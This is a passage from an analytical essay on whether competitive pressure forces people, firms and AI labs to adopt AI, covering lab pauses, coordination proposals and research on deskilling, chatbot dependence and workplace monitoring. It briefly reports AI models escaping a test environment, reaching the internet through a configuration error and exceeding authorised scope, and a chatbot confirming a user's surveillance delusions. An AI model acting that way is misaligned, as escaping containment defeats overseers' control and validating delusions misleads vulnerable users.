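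Surveys measure how many people use AI, but they rarely separate those who like it from those who have no choice. Allen reports that about 41% of Americans in one survey were using generative AI for work in November 2025. At about the same time, 32% of workers were employed by firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI. The surveys used different questions, so the gap may not be exact, but it suggests that some people bring AI to work before their employer has any policy on it. Their employer can hardly be forcing them, though they may still be trying to keep up with a colleague.

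A worker who dislikes AI will find it hard to refuse quietly. The software company logged each developer's monthly use of the tools, down to lines of code and money spent. The law also affects what she risks by refusing. Most American employers can dismiss workers without giving a reason. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor employees' performance. Two companies in the same market could therefore face equal competitive pressure but leave their workers with very different choices.

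Employers also have a reason not to press too hard. He and colleagues cite research on a "productivity pressure paradox", in which managers raise their expectations without giving people time to learn the tools, and so lose the gains they wanted. This is a reason to train people before enforcing the target, but it wouldn't help an engineer who doesn't want to use AI at all.

### How rivalry weakened a promise to pause

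The companies that build the most advanced AI have more freedom than their customers' employees, since they decide what to build and have the money to wait. They also watch one another closely.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new version it would delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors, but not necessarily otherwise. The reasoning is the same as in the adoption game. If a careful company stops and its rivals don't, it loses its position and the dangerous system gets built anyway. Anthropic's willingness to stop for safety now depends partly on how well other companies are doing, which is direct evidence of competitive pressure.

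Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also push companies to adopt responsible practices. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top" that works partly through hiring. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice there, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

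In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates mention a practice to seem like a good fit. His larger objection is that a company that leads by example on safety also leads the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Competition can spread a practice that attracts recruits, but it is much less likely to spread one that makes a company lose its lead.

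### The pauses of 2026

Even so, both leading companies held back several times in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced systems in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

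Anthropic had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 of them according to Fortune (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said no incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models.

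OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence that companies can resist competition, because a company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has good commercial reasons to stop and fix them even while it is still competing. Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei says no emergency required it. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

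The pauses were also short. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, a company that stopped all progress for 11 days would miss about 6% growth in that length. It would miss about 27% if it stopped for six weeks and about 67% if it stopped for 90 days. The actual loss was smaller because neither company stopped everything.

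Amodei's proposed speed limit has the same problem. He wants a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to develop its successors for 60 to 90 days. Until there is such a law, Anthropic will wait 14 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once AI starts improving itself in earnest, dangerous systems might be six generations away. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, compared with a year to a year and a half for six waits of 60 to 90 days.

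Nobody knows how long a delay Anthropic could have withstood. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that slowing down hurts their competitive position. Yet Anthropic's shares, which had started trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but there was no clear sign that investors reacted badly to the delay.

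### Asking for rules that bind everyone

Companies in the adoption game should want a rule that binds all of them, even though each would keep racing without one. Several have asked for something similar. Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He warned that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. On the day his second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

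Many of their employees want rules too. More than 1,100 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter asking the US government to help pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The AI Daily Brief points out that nearly every major technology company had signed a different letter only days earlier, urging the government to protect open-source AI. Nvidia and Microsoft led that effort, OpenAI joined late, and Anthropic did not sign. The industry is still far from agreeing on which rules it wants from the government.

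A request for regulation can also be self-serving, since an established company may be able to bear expensive rules more easily than a new one. Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, which makes this motive less likely but doesn't rule it out.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when tests find dangerous capabilities in one developer's model, other developers also pause related work, and everyone resumes only after meeting safety thresholds. This would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping. In all of the 2026 pauses, each company instead decided for itself when to stop and when to start again.

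Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement. If the attempt failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

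A national slowdown might lose the US less ground to China than Amodei's objection suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

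In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

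Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

Neither government agreed to develop AI more slowly. Even bitter rivals can agree to warn each other about a runaway system, because a warning helps both sides and weakens neither one's position. A limit on training would affect who is ahead, and each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

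### Four limits on useful technologies

Experience with other technologies shows that much depends on how large the competitive advantage is, how likely cheats are to be caught, and how far the enforcer's authority extends.

| Limit | Can anyone detect cheating? | How large is the advantage? | Who enforces the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on heritable gene editing | By sequencing DNA, but few people would look | Unproven so far | National courts and medical regulators |
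| Doping rules in sport | Only some of the time | Enough to decide a race | Sports bodies and the World Anti-Doping Agency |
| Nuclear power phase-outs | Easily, because reactors are hard to hide | Moderate, since other power sources exist | Each national government |
| Limits on working time | Only with honest records of hours | Moderate, since tired people produce less per hour | Labour inspectors, courts and unions |

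In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A court in Shenzhen later sentenced him to three years in prison. About 75 countries prohibit heritable editing, and no race to produce edited children has followed. But the girls' parents had little to gain, because doctors can protect a child from a father's HIV in simpler ways. No safe edit yet gives children a large advantage at school or work, so it is unclear whether the bans would hold if one did.

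Sport is a much harder test, because there is only one gold medal and a small physical advantage can win it. Researchers who questioned athletes anonymously at the 2011 World Championships in athletics estimated that more than 40% had doped in the previous year. Their method has critics, but routine tests usually catch only 1% or 2%. The rules probably still reduce the harm, since athletes who want to avoid detection can't take whatever dose they like. Enforcement also reduces athletes' autonomy. Top athletes, including those who have never doped, must tell testers where they will be for an hour every day.

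Nuclear power shows that a country can refuse a useful technology while its neighbours keep it. Austria built a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf and then voted narrowly in 1978 not to switch it on. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, although France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Both countries can burn other fuels, build wind farms or buy electricity from abroad, so refusing made power dirtier or more expensive without threatening their independence. Some countries have changed their minds as refusing became more expensive. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up the price of gas.

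Working-time law offers the closest parallel to the position of an employee who doesn't want to use AI. European Union rules limit the average working week to 48 hours, even though companies elsewhere can demand more. Britain kept this limit after leaving the Union but lets individual workers sign an opt-out, and employers may not punish those who refuse. Still, a job applicant who thinks her rivals will sign has a reason to do the same, so a right that each worker can give up protects her less than a rule that applies to everyone. Workers would also struggle to prove that they had exceeded the limit without records, which is why the European Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that employers must have a system for recording daily hours.

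A rule against dismissing people who decline to use AI would probably work at least as well as working-time law. National courts could enforce it, and the employer's logs would show who had declined. But an employer could still dismiss the same person for low output instead.

Limits on frontier training resemble doping rules in sport. Breaking them may bring a very large advantage, and no authority covers all the competitors. A huge data centre is much easier to find than a banned drug, but better training methods can spread without anyone building a huge data centre. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do some of what drug testers do, but companies would have to let these outsiders see their secrets.

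### Where compulsion is clearest

The argument that people are compelled to use AI is strongest for employees whose bosses make it a condition of the job. Coinbase fired engineers who refused, and it makes little difference to them whether the cause was competition or their chief executive's enthusiasm. We don't know how common this is. To find out, researchers could ask workers whether their employer requires them to use AI, whether they would use it anyway, and what happened to colleagues who refused. To connect the answers with competition, researchers would also need to know whether employers became stricter after a rival adopted AI.

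The evidence is much weaker for firms. Most still don't use AI, and nobody has shown that this is causing them to fail. The Census Bureau collects data on firms' sales, employment and closures. Researchers could link these data to firms' answers to its questions about AI, then follow pairs of similar firms, one with AI and one without, for several years. They would have to choose the pairs carefully, because well-run firms may both adopt AI earlier and grow faster for other reasons.

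Anthropic's change of policy shows that AI companies are under competitive pressure, but they have also shown that they can wait a few weeks. A delay long enough for a company to lose customers, staff or its leading position would be a more informative test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If OpenAI released a much better model in the meantime, Anthropic would have to decide how much longer to wait.

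## What is known about effects on bodies, minds and working life

A study can show that a drug, a chatbot or a work quota changes people without showing that they had to accept it. The acceleration argument depends on both, but hardly anyone has measured what people lose by refusing. Trials mostly measure effects on volunteers, who were free not to take part. Researchers sometimes ask people in surveys why they take a drug or use a tool, but seldom what would have happened to them if they hadn't.

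### Stimulants at college, at work and in the cockpit

Some people take pills to keep up. Wilson Compton and colleagues analysed an American government survey of about 102,000 adults from 2015 and 2016 and found that about 2% had misused a prescription stimulant, such as Adderall, in the previous year. More than half of these people said they mainly wanted to be alert or to concentrate. In Germany, the health insurer DAK reported in 2015 that 6.7% of employees had at some point taken prescription drugs, without a medical need, to improve their performance or mood at work, up from 4.7% six years earlier.

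Stimulant pills probably don't help much. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues published an experiment in which 40 healthy young adults took one of three stimulants or a placebo, then tried to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. On the drugs, they spent longer and tried more combinations, but the items they packed were worth less. Those who had done best on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. The experiment tested single doses on a laboratory puzzle, so the result may not apply to a week of exams, when staying awake may matter more than thinking well. Still, if the result holds more widely, a student who refuses the pills gives up very little.

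If students were forcing one another to take stimulants, use should be spreading, but surveys disagree on whether it is. The Monitoring the Future survey found that misuse of Adderall among final-year American high-school students fell by more than half between 2012 and 2022, although some students may have got prescriptions instead. The Global Drug Survey, which covers adults in many countries, found that the use of drugs to improve mental performance rose from about 5% to 14% between 2015 and 2017, but its respondents are not typical because they choose to fill in an online questionnaire about drugs.

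Pressure is much easier to find in the armed forces. In a survey of 464 American fighter and attack pilots after the 1991 Gulf War, 57% said they had used dextroamphetamine during the deployment. Such drugs can work well over short periods. John Caldwell and colleagues twice kept six army helicopter pilots awake for 40 hours. The pilots flew a simulator better on modafinil than on a placebo, though some felt sick or dizzy.

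The US Air Force described its "go pills" as voluntary. Under its consent form, however, a commander could decide that a pilot who declined them was unfit for the mission. The form drew public attention after April 2002, when two American pilots mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan and killed four of them. The pilots' lawyers partly blamed the pills, but the Air Force disputed this.

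A pilot who takes a drug to keep his place on a mission accepts a biological constraint. Military rivalry gives the commander a reason to want alert pilots, but the commander applies the pressure, and an air force could instead use more crews or fly shorter missions. The practice is also fairly easy to end because the drug wears off.

### Implants and embryos

Brain implants have so far gone to people who are seriously ill or disabled. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had fitted its device to about 20 people by early 2026, nearly all of them with severe paralysis. Most of the electrode threads in its first patient's brain slipped out of place within weeks, and engineers restored much of his control over a computer cursor by changing the software. Neuralink's rival Synchron, which inserts its device through a blood vessel, reported in 2024 that after a year none of six patients had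 died or become more disabled because of the implant.

Such patients can gain a great deal. In 2023 a team at Stanford described a woman with the nerve disease ALS whose implant turned her attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute. About a quarter of the words were wrong when she used a large vocabulary. People in ordinary conversation speak at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy worker would gain nothing from this implant, and no employer has a reason to ask for one. But one of Sparrow's worries has already come true. More than 350 people received artificial retinas from the company Second Sight, which later stopped supporting the devices and left their owners without repairs or upgrades.

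Embryo screening is further along, and parents can already buy it. A laboratory scores each embryo for a predicted trait, such as height or intelligence, by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, and the parents choose an embryo with a high score. It requires IVF, which accounted for about 2.6% of American births in 2023. Companies don't publish reliable figures on how many customers select for traits and how many only want to avoid disease.

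In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the top-scoring embryo instead of an average one would add, on average, about 2.5 centimetres in height or 2.5 IQ points. Companies have since claimed larger gains. The first child known to come from this kind of screening was born in 2020, so nobody can yet check the predictions against adults.

In 2023, Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported a survey that came close to testing whether an adoption race could start. Of about 6,800 Americans, 38% said they would probably use free screening during IVF to improve a child's chance of attending a top-100 college. The researchers told some respondents that 10% of people in their position used the service and told others that 90% did. Those who heard the higher figure were somewhat more willing to use it. Parents' fear that their child will fall behind could explain this, but so could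 people's tendency to take popularity as a sign of safety. The question was also hypothetical, and far fewer people might use the service if they faced a real decision and had to pay.

### Doctors who got used to AI

A colonoscopy lets a doctor look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied what happened when doctors who had become used to this help examined patients without it.

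*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI assistance at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, or in about 60 fewer patients per thousand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international panel of experts, describes this as a fall of about 6%, but it was six percentage points, or about a fifth of the earlier rate.

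The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the centres may have used AI for different kinds of patients. The detection rate was still lower after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other measured factors, but they could not adjust for unmeasured ones.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

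| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the improvement among inexperienced doctors using AI was statistically significant. It did not clearly last once they no longer had the AI, so they had neither lost skill nor learned much from using it.

For experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 was outside that range, but its interval reached 0.89, so a modest loss of skill would fit both studies. The studies also counted different growths. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI while they had it, and may never have come to rely on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes their results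 hard to interpret.

A third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), compared doctors who had trained with and without AI and came to a more positive conclusion, that AI-assisted training improved later work. However, it was retrospective and included only six doctors.

The three studies don't show whether doctors could refuse the AI. A hospital might adopt it to attract patients, to meet a quality target or because a manager liked it, and only the first reason has much to do with competition. The most likely harm is a missed adenoma, which would fall on a patient who had no part in the decision to use the AI. The doctor may never notice having become slightly worse at spotting adenomas.

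### Writing and reasoning with a chatbot

The best-known experiment on chatbots and thinking is also one of the weakest. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 54 people to write essays while wearing caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third a search engine and a third neither. After three sessions over several months, 18 returned for a fourth. In that session, those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided, and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

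The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting them. Some of these effects persisted when they wrote without the tool. Kosmyna and colleagues called the effects "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, welcome the research but doubt much of the interpretation. They calculate that a study of this design needed about 159 participants. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to a thousand statistical tests on the brain data and did not clearly explain how they had allowed for false positives. They also counted a connection only when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections did not necessarily have less brain activity. In one frequency band, ChatGPT users had more of these connections than unaided writers.

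The quoting results also fit poorly with the idea that all outside help builds up debt, since people who used a search engine quoted their essays as well as people who had no help. And it isn't surprising that people remember less of a text they did not write.

Larger experiments give better evidence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant that already held the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers removed the assistant without warning before the last three problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

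That gap was partly an artefact. Liu and colleagues had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people from the control group but only six from the AI group, where someone who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. In the second trial, with 667 people, they tested everyone before the AI appeared. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The skipping rates were closer, at 10% and 7%, and that difference could easily have been chance.

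How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had one. In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, and this probably explains part of the difference. The few in the AI group who reported not using it solved 89%, well above the control group, probably because they were already better at fractions.

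These effects followed a session of about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so the trials can't show what a year of use does. Participants also earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, which is unlike most exams and jobs.

In a smaller trial that was closer to real work, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Some ways of using AI did less harm than others, especially asking it to explain things. An engineer whose output target has doubled has more reason than a volunteer in a trial to simply paste in the answer. No one has tested whether deadlines encourage this, although an experiment could easily vary them.

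Evidence from students' everyday studying is starting to appear. *PAUSE* (2026) proposes a tool to help people notice how much thinking they leave to AI, and describes an analysis of 3.2 million exercises on a tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the problems it could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. A survey of 666 people by Michael Gerlich found that heavy AI users scored lower on critical thinking. It is less persuasive because participants rated themselves, and because people who dislike thinking hard may be more likely to use AI heavily.

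The design of the AI tool also matters. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 helped high-school students practise maths but left them worse at maths without it. A tutoring version that guided students through the steps reduced the harm.

No one knows whether these effects amount to a change across a whole population. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that AI companies' records show which tasks people do with AI but not whether they could do them alone. Experiments measure unaided ability, but only in narrow groups. Fan proposes linking the records of consenting users to independent tests, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

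### Handing decisions to a chatbot

People can also let a machine decide what they believe or do. *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

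Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical example, a user believed that colleagues or intelligence agencies were spying on them, and Claude told them this was confirmed. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with fewer than 1% of those on software.

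Most of these figures measure a risk of harm, because the researchers usually could not see what users did next. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they had done something they regretted, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had written, and some of them said afterwards, "It wasn't me".

Claude also did the rating. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only in the severe cases. Among conversations that users chose to give feedback on, the share with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. However, the mix of people giving feedback may have changed, and the researchers do not attribute the rise to any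 one cause.

Competition seems to have had little to do with this. Users commonly asked for the scripts and verdicts, and they rated the risky conversations higher than average. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had adopted a false belief, so approval should not be treated as proof that someone is still deciding freely. Ratings were lower when users had come to regret what they did.

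Some users may still have had few alternatives. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed heavy dependence on Claude, the user's other support had collapsed, because friends and family were absent or estranged or because the user had rejected them. A person with nobody else to ask has less autonomy than one with a choice of advisers, even when no rival or employer is pressing her to use AI.

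*Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, an essay collection from Imagining the Digital Future, mostly predicts that people will give up their independence because AI is easy to use, which it calls "happy addiction". The essays are opinions from people who were asked about resilience, but this explanation fits the Claude study better than an adoption race does.

Convenience also affects how carefully people check a machine's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In another study, people who wrote with an opinionated chatbot moved towards its opinions, both in their text and in their later beliefs. These effects can occur without time pressure, but a reviewer with twice the usual workload has more reason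 to avoid the extra effort.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats autonomy as a combination of authenticity (having values that are one's own) and agency (being able and free to act on them). Both depend on competence, so on this account losing the ability to reason through a problem threatens autonomy even if nobody forces a person to use AI. *Who's in Charge?* is stricter about what counts as disempowerment. It argues that somebody who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without becoming disempowered, because she didn't need the skill to understand her situation or act on her values.

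The international report says the evidence on autonomy is thin. Researchers do not agree on how to define or measure autonomy when people use AI, companies share little data, and there are few long-term studies. The report says it is highly speculative that many small losses could add up to a wider social failure. It does note pressure to adopt AI, and warns that organisations and governments with reasons to introduce it quickly may leave too little time to study its effects. One remedy it mentions is "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on AI.

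### Chatbots, companions and human contact

People who use chatbots a lot tend to be lonelier, but the loneliness may have come before the heavy use. Trials can help establish which came first.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the largest early trial, which came from OpenAI and MIT. The researchers assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) says that they registered their questions in advance and paid each participant $100. People who spent longer talking to the chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. But participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer conversations. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion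 Chatbot Use* (2025) adds that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so changes over the month may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

A later month-long trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), compared AI that tried to build a relationship with the user to AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points at the time, but the benefit faded over repeated conversations. It had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, the interval around the estimate was narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect in either direction, at least within a month.

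Some findings are positive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which an AI companion eased loneliness for up to a week. It helped more than YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, 3% of users of the companion app Replika said it had helped prevent them from killing themselves. These are self-reports, but even a small share of a popular app's users could be a lot of lives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that chatbots designed for mental health care can produce small to moderate improvements in depression.

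The same review discusses a study in which texting a human peer every day relieved loneliness more than an AI companion did. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of companions to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. If this link is causal, a companion could help in the short term but do harm over a year, and a one-week experiment would miss the harm.

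*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) had people stop using AI. Those who stopped were less lonely and spent more time with others. The study covers AI use in general and suggests this explanation: people who ask AI for help with a task no longer need to ask someone they know.

This finding matters more to the acceleration argument than the trials of AI companions do, because the people affected were not necessarily looking for an artificial friend. An engineer at the software company could have lost conversations with her colleagues even if she never used AI, because they might have stopped bringing her questions. She could not have restored that contact alone. But the trial measured the effects on people who gave up AI rather than on those around them, and anyone whose job required AI would have found it hard to take part.

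Severe dependence appears to be uncommon. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI is assessing its own product, and outsiders lack the data to check the estimate.

### Monitoring and the pace of work

Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign tasks, monitor workers or judge their performance, is already common. In an OECD survey published in 2025, which covered more than 6,000 firms, 90% of American managers said their firm used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The tools range from shift planners to systems that count every item a warehouse worker picks.

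Monitoring makes people slightly more stressed on average and doesn't seem to make them more productive. A 2023 analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with about 23,000 people. Electronic monitoring had a correlation of almost exactly zero with performance and 0.11 with stress, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. These averages can hide a lot of variation, because a camera in a lorry affects people differently from a timer on a call-centre desk.

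If monitoring doesn't improve performance, its use is difficult to explain by competition alone, because a firm that does without it should lose nothing. Managers may believe that it works, or may like the control. Monitoring could also improve performance in jobs where output is easy to count, even if it doesn't elsewhere.

Warehouses are the clearest example of such jobs. A 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, found that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. According to the report, an internal Amazon team had linked the speed of work to injuries and recommended changes, but the company did not adopt them because it feared hurting productivity. Amazon called the report misleading, said the internal analysis was flawed and pointed out that its injury rates had fallen since 2019.

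Robots have had a mixed effect on injuries in Amazon warehouses. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared injury records from warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40% lower in the robotic warehouses, but less serious ones were 77% higher. The researchers suggest that robots take over heavy lifting and long walks, leaving people with faster and more repetitive work. This supports the idea that when the rest of a process speeds up, pressure falls on the people in it. Whether workers are better off overall depends on how bad the less serious injuries get.

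Their employer can compel these workers to meet a quota, since someone who keeps missing it can lose her job. It is less certain that competition forces the employer to set the quota. If Amazon's injury rate is well above average, many other warehouses stay in business with a lower one. However, some of them store furniture or machine parts and don't promise next-day delivery, and those that do promise it may be losing customers to Amazon.

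The law can loosen this kind of constraint. Since 2022 California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas, and has forbidden quotas that leave no time for meal or toilet breaks. In 2024 the state fined Amazon nearly $6 million for failing to disclose quotas at two warehouses. Amazon contested the fine.

### Evidence of effects and evidence of compulsion

In the table, evidence for an effect is strong if good studies agree and moderate if they are small, brief or hard to generalise from. Evidence for compulsion concerns what happens to people who refuse, and is marked "untested" where the studies discussed here did not examine that. Workplace mandates to use AI would rank higher for compulsion than most of the AI studies below, but the dismissals at companies such as Coinbase come without any measurement of the effects on the people who stayed.

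| Constraint | Evidence for an effect | Evidence for compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulants among students and workers | Moderate that people take them to perform better, weak that they succeed | Weak, since no study shows what abstainers lose |
| Wakefulness drugs for military pilots | Moderate, from small simulator trials | Strong for pressure from commanders |
| Brain implants | Strong benefits for a few disabled patients, none shown for healthy people | None so far |
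| Embryo screening for traits | Weak, with small predicted gains that nobody has checked in adults | Weak, from one hypothetical survey |
| Loss of skill in colonoscopy | Mixed, with one fall, one null result and one small positive study | Untested |
| Worse unaided reasoning after using AI | Moderate for short-term effects, weak for lasting ones | Untested |
| Handing beliefs and decisions to a chatbot | Moderate that it happens, with severe cases rare | Weak, since users often sought it |
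| Loneliness and less human contact | Mixed for companions, moderate for giving up AI in general | Untested |
| Monitoring and work quotas | Moderate for stress and for minor injuries in warehouses | Strong for pressure from employers, weak for competition as its cause |

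## Would people be reshaped or replaced?

Amazon sets quotas for its warehouse pickers because robots still can't handle every item as cheaply as people can. If they could, the company would have no reason to hurry the pickers or even employ them. The acceleration argument therefore applies only while employers still need people, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this need will last long.

In the earlier example of a ten-hour job, halving the time the human part took made the work 10.5 times faster than without AI, but giving that part to AI as well would make it 20 times faster.

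Whether an employer hands a task to a machine also depends on cost. Suppose a person checks a document for $40. A machine does it equally well for $320, but its price halves every year. After three years the machine is as cheap as the person. If she learns to work twice as fast for the same pay, each document costs $20 and she can compete for a fourth year. To last a fifth, she has to double her speed again. The pressure on her rises as the machine gets cheaper, then stops when she can't keep up.

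### Faster horses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people would lose this race quickly. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) warns that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. On the book's website, in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare enhanced people to cyborg horses. It may be possible to build a cyborg horse that can keep up with a racing car, but nobody could have done it with the technology of 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T, even with a twenty-year head start.

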